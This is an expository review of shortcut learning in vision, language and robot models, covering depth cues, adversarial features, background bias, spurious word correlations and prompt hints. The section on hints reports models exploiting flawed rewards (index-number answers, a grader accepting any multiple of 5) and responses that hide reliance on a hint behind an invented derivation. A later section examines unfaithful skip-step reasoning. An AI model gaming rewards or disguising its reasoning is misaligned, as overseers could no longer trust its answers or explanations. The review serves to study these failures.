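It also cannot always identify the graph. Suppose a designer has only the training figures from the shadow example and thinks vehicles and a mast are equally likely to have cast the shadows. The detector will operate in sunny weather, half the pictures will contain vehicles, and any mast will spend equal time at each site. The right probability for a picture with a shadow is 0.9 if vehicles cast the shadows and 0.5 if a mast does, so the designer's best estimate is 0.7. The calculation is correct, but the equal weights are the designer's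 assumption. More pictures like those in the training set, labelled only for shadows and vehicles, would give no reason to change the weights, but looking at what casts the shadows would.

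## Experiments on what image models use

Experimenters can edit a cue in a picture to test whether a trained model relies on it. They don't need a causal graph of the scene to do this, but the test doesn't show whether the model ought to rely on the cue.

### Shadows beneath obstacles

MonoDepth is a network that estimates the distance to everything in a single photograph. To find out which cues it relied on, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street scenes from KITTI, a collection of pictures from a camera on a moving car. A distant car looks smaller, and it touches the road at a point closer to the horizon. Either fact is enough to calculate the distance Z:

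Z = fH / h or Z = fY / y.

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height, and h is its height in the picture. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the car touches the road. The first formula requires knowing the object's real size, while the second requires flat ground and a known camera height and tilt.

The experimenters moved the cars to as much as three times their original distance, changing their vertical position and size in the image together or separately. When both changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the position changed, the estimates were slightly too high and varied more. Changing only the size left the estimated distance the same. MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on vertical position.

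That cue works well as long as the camera keeps the same tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated tilts of two or three degrees by cropping pictures at different heights, and found that the horizon in MonoDepth's output moved only 71% as far as it should have. For example, if f is 700 pixels and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a car that touches the road 35 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away. If the camera's tilt shifts the picture by 10 pixels and the network corrects for only 7 of them, it will place the car at about 28 or 33 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

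To use vertical position, the network also has to find where an object meets the ground. When the experimenters pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth missed both and its output showed flat road. When they added a dark shadow beneath each object, the network detected the dog and the part of the fridge below the gap between its two doors. Nearly all the cars in KITTI have a shadow underneath, which provides a high-contrast bottom edge. Removing the middle of a car had no significant effect, but without the bottom edge the network detected the car's sides as two separate thin objects.

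As in case A, the object casts the shadow and the network uses the shadow as evidence about the object. The experiment shows that MonoDepth relied on this evidence. A real fridge would usually darken the road beneath it, unlike the pasted one, so the experiment does not show how often MonoDepth would miss a real fridge. It also covered only one network and one collection of pictures.

### How people use shadows

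People also use cast shadows to judge depth. In *Cast Shadow Illusions*, Kersten and Mamassian describe an animation in which a green square stays still in front of a checkerboard while its shadow moves. The square seems to move in depth, although its size never changes. In another animation, a ball crosses a picture of a box along a diagonal path. If its shadow also moves diagonally, the ball seems to slide along the floor to the back of the box. If the shadow moves horizontally, the ball seems to rise into the air. The ball's image doesn't shrink, as it would if the ball were moving back, but viewers largely ignore this. In these animations people, like MonoDepth, give apparent size little weight when another cue conflicts with it.

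Shadows are useful partly because an object higher up in a picture may be either farther away or floating. According to *Distance mis-estimations can be reduced with specific shadow locations*, earlier experiments found that a shadow helps people tell which.

People see this effect even without a realistic shadow. A solid yellow slab in place of the ball's shadow also changes the ball's apparent path. Ouhnana and Kingdom (2016), in *Objects Versus Shadows as Influences on Perceived Object Motion*, found that even a second ball can change it, though a shadow had more influence overall. Outside the laboratory, on a grey day when real shadows are faint, a wet spot on the road can look like a man's shadow and make him appear to levitate.

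The same shadow can be relevant to one human task and a nuisance in another. Shadows help people locate objects, but a shadow that falls across an object adds edges that aren't part of the object and can make it harder to recognize. Kersten and Mamassian cite an experiment in which incongruent shadows affected a motor task but not recognition.

### Shadows in current models

More recent models contain much information about shadows. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, called probes, to decide from the internal features of 20 vision models whether a given shadow belonged to a given object. They tested five other depth cues in similar ways, and models that did well on the cues tended to be better at estimating depth. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the models rely on shadows.

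Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, tested whether models that answer questions about pictures can relate a shadow to the light in the scene. They made three kinds of picture from 458 real scenes. One kept an object's shadow, one removed it, and one mirrored the object and its shadow together, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the rest of the scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally.

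| | Direction of a visible shadow (three choices) | Direction of a removed shadow (three choices) | Which of two shadows is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 46.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| People | 93.2 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

None of the 19 open models scored above 44% on the removed shadows or 56% on the choice between two shadows. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help. But the models did better when an image generator first drew the missing shadow and they then read its direction, so the scenes contained the necessary information. The team ran the proprietary models in June 2026.

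A vehicle detector has to account for lighting when it uses shadows. A missing shadow is only weak evidence against a vehicle under cloud, and a dark patch that points the wrong way for the light is probably not a vehicle's shadow. A model that can detect a shadow's direction but can't relate it to the light will have difficulty making these distinctions.

The human scores may overstate how well people usually judge shadows. Kersten and Mamassian report that people are not very good at judging whether a shadow in a picture is physically correct, even when they look carefully. Morita and colleagues tested three master's students, who compared a correct shadow directly with a mirrored one.

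### Patterns that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations work by changing features that do help predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" treats a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each picture has a label y, which is either 1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every picture. The paper claims that ordinary collections of pictures contain many useful features that are not robust.

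The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including dogs, frogs and trucks:

1. Train a network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a target class and alter the pixels slightly until the network gives that class as its answer.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the result may be an ordinary dog with the label "cat".
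4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The team repeated this with a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

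The fixed rule makes the more convincing test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns to go by the visible dog will get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, so it must have relied on something else that the alterations had changed.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people chose the standard of similarity that makes the altered picture count as unchanged. They conclude that making networks robust and interpretable will require building human priors into training. But the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether these features would still work on pictures from another camera. As Buckner argued, some of them may be artefacts.

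### Objections and replies

Altering a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat might also add faint traces of robust cat features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a simple classifier on only the robust features of the altered pictures. When the target classes were random, the classifier got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, so leakage explains part of that result. When the target classes followed the fixed rule, it got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no evidence of leakage in that case.

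Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also showed that the paper's definition covers two quite different things.

The first is an *ensemble* of many weak features. Suppose each of 100 pixels has an average brightness of 0.2 in pictures of frogs and −0.2 in pictures of trucks, with a standard deviation of 1, and the pixels vary independently within each class. Guessing the class from one pixel is right 58% of the time, while guessing from the sum of all 100 is right 98% of the time. Lowering each pixel by only 0.4 moves the average sum for frogs from 20 to −20, which is the average for trucks.

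The other is a *contaminated* feature, which mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Suppose the sky's colour correlates 0.9 with the label and small alterations hardly change it. A faint texture is uncorrelated with the label, but a small alteration can shift it by one standard deviation. If we define f as 0.6 times the sky's colour plus 0.8 times the texture, the average of y·f is 0.54, and an adversary can reduce it to −0.26 by changing the texture. The definition then counts f as useful but not robust, although all its useful information comes from the sky's colour.

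In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that the definition allows contaminated features, but pointed out that these couldn't explain the fixed-rule result. With such features, the alterations would change only the texture, so the new network would learn to associate each sky with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected more generally to the definition. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on all the real data and differs only on altered pictures, much as grue matches green in every case observed so far.

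Nakkiran also found adversarial examples that don't depend on useful features. He altered pictures to fool one network but not a group of ten others trained for the same task. These pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind of adversarial example. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, a network trained on his examples got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the usual kind. The original team accepted this result and said it had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that don't directly use such features "adversarial bugs".

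Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the pictures. He trained a network briefly, used it to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. In Wallace's view, the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one. If so, the success of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is a special case of this copying.

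The original team replied that copying features was what they had meant. For instance, a moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. Copying wouldn't help if the features were useless on ordinary pictures. The team also noted that the new network did not learn to classify ordinary pictures from Nakkiran's pictures, even though their labels matched the first network's answers.

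The reply explains why the copied features must be useful. But Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels isn't enough to prove that the features are invisible, because a model can also learn this way from visible features such as green grass. The evidence for invisible features comes from combining tiny alterations with the fixed rule.

### Is the background irrelevant?

The best-known example of reliance on a background is a network trained on pictures of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues used it as a thought experiment. *How Far Is Too Far?* found that recent models still use backgrounds.

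Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, measured the effect of switching backgrounds. They used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six places. In the hard version of one test, most bulldogs in the training pictures are in a jungle, most dachshunds on a mountain, most labradors in snow and most corgis in a desert, while the rest of each breed are on a beach. In the test pictures, each breed appears against a background that belonged to a different breed in training, so every bulldog, for example, is on a mountain.

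With ordinary training, a standard network got 71.3% of these pictures right, compared with 98–99% when the backgrounds followed the training pattern. A network that used only the background would have got none right, so this one must have used the dogs as well. In a harder test, two breeds swapped their two usual backgrounds with the other two breeds, and accuracy fell to 58.7%. Invariant risk minimization raised the scores to 74.9% and 60.9%, but with a smaller network it did slightly worse than ordinary training on both tests. The best method for the larger network reached 80.4% and 68.9%.

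Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that people also use context, and that doing so isn't always harmful. They consider it harmful when the background alone makes a classifier report an object that isn't there. A classifier shouldn't answer "cow" when shown an empty pasture. But if fog hides half of an animal, the pasture is a good reason to think it's a cow and not a camel.

The correlation between the dogs' breeds and backgrounds is clearly sampling-induced. The researchers decided which breed went with which place, so the backgrounds are not evidence of breed outside the collection. Waterbirds, a popular test set made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water, is less clear. Its makers chose the combinations, but real ducks spend more time on lakes than woodpeckers do, so someone identifying distant birds in the wild could reasonably take the lake into account.

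These tests measure a model's reliance on a feature well, but they can't show by themselves that the reliance was a mistake. If experimenters reverse a correlation, any classifier that used it will lose accuracy, even one that gave it exactly the weight the training data justified.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) identify over-reliance on a cue without first deciding that the cue is irrelevant. They distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They then compare the network's reliance on each cue with that of the best possible classifier for the same data.

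Suppose a vehicle's shape gives the right answer in 90% of pictures and its shadow in 85%, with independent errors. Half the pictures contain a vehicle. The two cues disagree in

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 22%

of pictures, and in those the shape is right about 61% of the time. A classifier that follows the shape whenever they disagree will be right 90% of the time overall, while one that follows the shadow will be right only 85% of the time. The purpose of training is to minimize errors on pictures like these, so following the shadow is a mistake by that standard. We don't have to consider other sites or have any opinion about whether a shadow is a proper sign of a vehicle.

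In their first experiments, Hermann and colleagues generated two numbers for each example, a core cue and a shortcut cue, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers. The core cue was right 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut's predictivity and made it more available by multiplying its signal. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the best classifier exactly, and they defined

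shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best classifier's reliance on it.

Reliance here is how closely the answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core cue. The subtraction matters because the two cues were correlated beyond what the label explained, and even the best classifier used the shortcut to some extent.

When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. With the paper's settings, the best classifier would be right 90.7% of the time, compared with 85% for one that used the shortcut alone. Linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable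 guide.

The paper also derives this bias mathematically for a very wide network with two layers, using some approximations. Let a₁ and a₂ be the strengths of the two signals, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be numbers that increase with the cues' predictivity. In a network with a common kind of nonlinear unit (ReLU), the difference in sensitivity to the two cues has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

In a linear network the difference is zero. By the paper's conversion, μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The nonlinear network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's.

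Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on the Waterbirds pictures, in which the bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. If the background is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the bird's, the bird is more likely to be right when the two disagree, by odds of about 5 to 1. But as backgrounds became more predictive in training, the networks made far more mistakes on birds with the "wrong" background than the best classifier would have. Enlarging the birds, removing parts of the background or taking out its colour reduced these mistakes. The networks showed a similar bias with pictures of faces, where they had to predict whether annotators had called someone attractive and the other cue was whether the person was smiling. How much weight a smile deserves in that prediction can be calculated even though attractiveness is a matter of taste.

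The result for photographs is a little less certain than the result for artificial data. The best classifier in the comparison receives the bird's type directly, while the network must infer it from pixels. If a network could identify the bird only 90% of the time, it should rely on a background that was right 95% of the time. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments with 100 numbers, because a simple linear calculation recovers both cues from the input.

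We also can't infer from the size of the bias how much accuracy the network loses, because Hermann and colleagues measured the bias on evenly spaced combinations of the two cues, including some that rarely occur in the data.

The measure also cannot detect every shortcut that designers worry about. If the mast's shadow in case B predicts vehicles better than their shape does at the training sites, the best classifier for those sites relies on the shadow when shadow and shape disagree. A network that does the same has no shortcut bias by this measure, even if it performs badly at other sites.

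## Experiments on language models and agents

In text, a cue can be a single word. "Amazing" usually indicates that a film review is positive, but its effect depends on the words around it, as in "an amazing waste of money". Researchers disagree about whether a model can legitimately rely on such a correlation.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that all correlations between single words and labels in a language-understanding task are spurious. If a task has two equally common labels, they think the probability of each label given any single word should be 1/2. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*, because solving it requires combining words.

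They accept that most real reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that using this fact helps a system meant only to classify reviews accurately. They object to using it in a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. So even this very general definition depends on what the system is being used or tested for.

A simple model shows how such correlations arise. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in the positive and negative reviews that a writer thinks of, but the writer rejects a negative review containing the word with probability r and thinks of another. Among the reviews that remain,

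P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, this is about 0.67. Collecting more reviews from the same writer makes the correlation easier to detect but doesn't weaken it.

Gardner and colleagues looked for these correlations in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Many words correlated with a label, even ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". The team then gave a trained model single words as its only input. On average, the probability it assigned to "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for words that correlated strongly with that label than for words that didn't. The differences for "contradiction" and "neutral" were 12.5 and 7.9 points.

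The model had therefore learned the correlations. But a reader who sees only one word should use whatever that word indicates, so the experiment doesn't show that the model gives single words too much weight when the input is a whole sentence.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that words can be informative about a label in different ways. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

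A word can also matter without being informative. Suppose a collection contains four reviews in equal numbers:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Good | Positive |
| Not good | Negative |
| Bad | Negative |
| Not bad | Positive |

Half the reviews containing "not" are positive, as are half of those containing "good" and half of those containing "bad". No single word predicts the label by itself, so this is a competency problem. Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment.

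Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on words such as "pizza", which are informative about a label even though replacing them would not change it. These correlations depend on how often people write about particular things, which varies between collections of text, while the meanings of words are much more stable. But finding such words requires knowledge of the language and the task, because statistics can show that "pizza" is informative but not whether replacing it would change the label.

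Making every word uninformative would also be very difficult. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, which has only three slots per sentence, doing so requires several exact balances, such as negation being equally common in positive and negative reviews. A realistic grammar would require many more such balances.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Two quantities from Judea Pearl's work on causation describe more precisely how a label depends on a feature. Let Y be the label and X the feature, and write Y(X = x) for the label the example would have had if X had been x. The *probability of necessity* is

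PN = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y).

To find it, we take examples that have both the feature and the label, remove the feature, and ask how often the label changes. The *probability of sufficiency* is

PS = P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y).

We take examples with neither the feature nor the label, add the feature, and measure how often the label appears. These quantities resemble Yablo's "required" and "enough", but they compare a feature's presence with its absence, rather than broader descriptions with narrower ones.

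For example, the hypothesis "The man is not eating" contradicts the premise "A man is eating". Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary there for the label "contradiction". Adding "not" to the hypothesis "The man is eating" produces a contradiction, but adding it to "The man is a doctor" doesn't, since the premise gives no information about his job. If these two hypotheses without "not" are equally common, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1/2.

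Both probabilities are zero for a vehicle's shadow if the target is the vehicle itself. They are useful for targets that come after the cue, such as a reader's judgement or an annotator's tag.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) scores a feature as *non-spurious* to the extent that it is causally sufficient for the label, and as *efficient* to the extent that it is causally necessary. Adding a dog's face to a picture makes annotators tag it "dog", but adding grass doesn't, so grass is spurious. "A dog's face and four legs" is inefficient because annotators would still recognize a dog with one leg out of view.

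Their combined score is the probability that the label would appear with the feature and not without it:

PNS = P(Y(X = x) = y and Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y).

Nobody can observe the same picture both with and without a feature, but experiments can put a lower limit on the score:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(X = x)) − P(Y = y | do(X ≠ x)).

If adding a dog's face raises the probability of the tag from 0.05 to 0.95, PNS is at least 0.9.

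A feature can be important even if its limit is low. In the collection of four reviews, half are negative whether we put "not" in all of them or in none, so the limit for "not" and a negative label is zero. The true PNS is 1/2, because adding "not" to a review with "good" makes it negative. Wang and Jordan also define a conditional score, which holds the other features fixed. When the other word is "good", adding "not" raises the probability of a negative label from 0 to 1, so the score is 1.

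The method estimates these limits from a single labelled dataset, without experiments. It first estimates the hidden factors that make parts of the input occur together, such as the general design of a picture. It then compares examples that have similar hidden factors but differ in the feature, and searches for a representation in which each feature has a high conditional score. In tests on coloured pictures of the digits 3 and 8, the method predicted new data better than an ordinary network when the correlation between colour and digit in training was above 0.5.

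If two cues always occur together, however, they can't be compared this way, and the method rejects both. In the stars-and-moons problem, it would select neither shape nor location. This is cautious when evidence is missing, but it leaves the designer without a classifier.

### Punctuation and "not"

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the same probabilities to distinguish between features that researchers call spurious. Punctuation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a review's sentiment, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but isn't sufficient, so a model should use it together with other words.

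They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which doesn't quite capture this idea. Among the four short reviews, the only positive one without "not" is "good", and adding "not" makes it negative. PS is therefore 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is zero, although half the reviews containing "not" are positive. The formula leaves out "not bad" because it starts only from examples without the feature. The definition fits better for natural language inference, where many neutral sentences stay neutral after someone adds "not".

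The experiments used this task. To estimate PN, the team had a language model replace the relevant words in 20 examples, then labelled the edited examples themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (when most words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise) and 0 for punctuation. The first two figures are rough because there were so few examples.

The team then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on data in which the labels were equally common within each group. After training only on examples with a double exclamation mark, it did about equally well on examples with and without one. After training only on pairs with high word overlap, it did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the right answer was "entailment". Recognizing that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" takes knowledge of geography, which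 high-overlap pairs seldom require. Balancing the labels removed the correlation between word overlap and label, but did not teach the model what it needed for low-overlap pairs.

Another method removes a feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly deleting the directions that a simple classifier could use to detect it. Deleting punctuation made little difference to accuracy, but deleting word overlap eventually caused a large drop, particularly for high-overlap pairs whose right answer was not "entailment".

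The next table shows how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the model's representation after different kinds of training. Higher numbers mean easier recovery.

| Training method | Double exclamation mark | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Discarding examples to balance the labels | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Group-DRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group | 14.7 | 4.7 |
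| Product of experts, which discounts examples the feature predicts | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, which also discounts such examples | 48.5 | 3.9 |

Word overlap stayed at least as easy to recover as before, which makes sense if the model needs it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that punctuation becomes harder to recover, but only two of the four corrective methods clearly had this effect.

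Testing whether a model relies *too much* on a necessary feature is harder than testing whether it relies on it at all. Deleting "not" should change the answer, so a changed answer doesn't indicate an error. Researchers therefore hold the feature fixed and vary the rest of the text, but the new text can be harder for other reasons. On high-overlap pairs where "entailment" was wrong, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data, and 56.2% of the time when they came from a specially written test. The test used constructions that were rare in training, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so unfamiliar grammar may account for part of the gap.

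### Hints in a prompt

Language models can also rely on hints about the answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard math and coding problems that began "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. They counted a response as *shortcut reasoning* if the model answered correctly with the hint but incorrectly without it.

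They also studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training. In one setting, the index number of each mathematics problem was also its answer. In another, the program that rewarded correct answers also rewarded any number divisible by 5. For this second setting, they removed the flaw from the program instead of changing the problem, and checked whether the same answer was still rewarded.

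The test for shortcut reasoning stopped the model after each step of its written reasoning, made it answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were. Models using a shortcut tended to be confident early. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a mathematics response that used the professor's hint scored higher than one that didn't in about 78% of comparisons. The figure for index numbers was about 87%.

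The removal test alone can't show that using a hint is wrong, although the team regards shortcut reasoning as a failure. If the professor has worked out the problem correctly, the professor's statement is an effect of the true answer, just as a vehicle's shadow is an effect of the vehicle. A model that follows the statement is then inferring a cause from its effect, which is ordinary anticausal prediction.

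Suppose a question has four choices. A model working alone is right 40% of the time and the professor is right 95% of the time. Their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong choices. If the model's own work points to B and the professor says C, the relative weights are

- 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for C,
- 0.05/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0067 for B, and
- 0.05/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0033 for each of A and D.

C therefore has a probability of about 93%, and a model should choose it if the goal is a correct answer. Without the hint, the model would choose B and be wrong, so the removal test would classify the better decision as a shortcut. The test would also classify a doctor's correct diagnosis as a shortcut if the doctor needed a scan to reach it.

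The test can also miss a model that copies the hint. If the model could have solved the problem alone, its answer is still right when the hint is removed, so the response doesn't count as shortcut reasoning. Even a model that ignored all hints and got half its answers right at random would be right with the hint and wrong without it a quarter of the time.

It helps to ask separately whether a hint is reliable, whether the task permits using it, and whether the model discloses using it.

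The index numbers were perfectly reliable in training only because the experimenters had put the answers there. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on them failed when the number was missing or misleading. The professor's hint was also always right in their data, but a model cannot infer that from a single prompt. It has to judge the hint from background information about professors and from whether the prompt's author might have invented the professor.

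Students are not allowed to use an answer key in an exam, even though no hint is more reliable, because the examiner wants to find out what they can do without it. An engineer who needs the right load for a bridge has no such reason to ignore a colleague's correct calculation. Using the same hint for the same problem can therefore be acceptable in one setting and cheating in another.

Disclosure depends on what the model writes. One response might say "The professor says C, and I couldn't confirm it", while another presents an invented derivation of C. Both rely equally on the hint, and the removal test gives the same result for both, but only the second misleads someone who wants to check the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe shortcut reasoning as concealed, but their rule for labelling responses doesn't test for concealment. Early confidence doesn't show concealment either, since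 anyone who trusts a good informant will be confident early.

### When the written steps are the less reliable cue

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on chains of arithmetic such as

a × b − c → d − c → answer,

where d should equal a × b and all calculations are modulo 97. They corrupted some of the numbers in the original expression and some of the values of d, but kept the answers correct. After training, they replaced d with a random number. If the final answer changed to match, the network was reasoning *stepwise*. If it stayed the same, the network was working directly from the original expression, which they call *skip-step* reasoning and regard as unfaithful.

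Networks reasoned stepwise when the intermediate step had little corruption, and ignored that step when the corruption passed a threshold. In one experiment, 1% of the original expressions and 10% of the intermediate steps contained a corrupted number. The network first learned to reason stepwise, then became uncertain whenever the original expression and the intermediate step disagreed, and finally ignored the intermediate step.

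By the end, the network was relying on the original expression, which was the better cue. Answers worked out from it were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 90% for answers worked out from the intermediate step. Skipping the step was a sound way to predict the answer, but the written steps no longer showed where the answer came from. When the corruption rates were reversed, the network continued to reason step by step.

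With small amounts of noise, networks continued to use the intermediate step even when it was slightly less reliable, apparently because it requires only one calculation instead of two. When the experimenters made the original expression more complicated, networks switched away from the intermediate step only at higher noise levels. This resembles the preference for easily available cues that Hermann and colleagues found in image models.

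Wang and colleagues also argue that shortcut features make reasoning less faithful. They trained a network on chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38, and examined cases where c was 0, 2 or 19. But when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so the network is correct to leave the answer unchanged when d changes.

A perfect stepwise reasoner would keep the same answer after a random change to d in all cases where c is 0, half of those where c is 19, and about 5% of those where c is 2. If the three values are equally common, it would keep its answer in about 52% of these special cases, compared with about 8% of cases across all values of c. A raw difference between the two sets is therefore not evidence of skipped steps. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its definition of the measure about which direction would indicate skipping.

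### Agents that follow the wrong cue

Because an agent acts instead of only giving an answer, a mistaken cue can lead it to carry out the wrong task competently. A well-known early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as going to the coin, and the agents had learned something closer to going right.

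Recent robots have a similar problem with spoken or written instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the experimenters gave robots two instructions but swapped the visual cues that had accompanied them in training. The cue was the camera's position in one simulation and the background colour in another. A real robot had to put a cup on the left or the right, and the cue was the cup's colour, sometimes together with a blue towel in the background.

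With the cues crossed in this way, the experimenters recorded how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the task that matched the cue. An attempt could also fail in other ways.

| Cue | Model | Success with usual pairing | Success when crossed | Followed the cue when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position (simulation) | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera position (simulation) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
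| Background colour (simulation) | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour (simulation) | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Both π0 and SmolVLA nearly always failed when the simulations crossed the cues. π0 did the task that matched the cue, while SmolVLA never attempted that task and failed to complete the right one. Success rates alone would have made the two models look almost equally dependent on the cue. SmolVLA-V1, a variant of SmolVLA with a different vision-language component, behaved much more like π0 in the background test, where it followed the cue every time. So the training data alone did not determine which cue a model learned.

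The paper's remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the visual features, while the rest of the training makes it harder to identify the task from them. With crossed camera positions, this raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48% and reduced its shortcut rate from 99% to 0%. It was less reliable for a related model, π0.5, which still followed the cue about 90% of the time in one of three training runs.

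After scrubbing, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, but the robot relied more on the instruction.

In these experiments the instruction fully specifies the task, so a robot that understands it learns nothing more from the cup's colour. Following the colour is a mistake because the designers want the robot to follow the instruction. But if someone said only "put the cup where it belongs", and green cups had always gone on the right, the colour would be good evidence of where the person wanted the cup.

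### Can models tell when a shortcut applies?

A model could use such cues safely if it could recognize when they work. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, tested this ability in arithmetic. They use "shortcut" to mean a valid method that saves work, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 3,400 − 68. Their 4,800 problems come in matched versions, with a strong shortcut, a weak one or none.

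The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and Llama-3.1-8B. On four-digit problems with a strong shortcut, they used a shortcut in 20–39% of their answers when told to work step by step, and in 68–86% when told to rely on number sense and easy calculations. The second instruction raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on longer numbers, but the smallest models did not improve or got worse.

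The models nearly always answered yes when asked whether a problem had a faster solution. They identified 83–100% of problems with a strong shortcut, but correctly rejected only 0–21% of those without one. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time and was right 66% of the time, because about two-thirds of the problems had a shortcut. No other model had higher overall accuracy.

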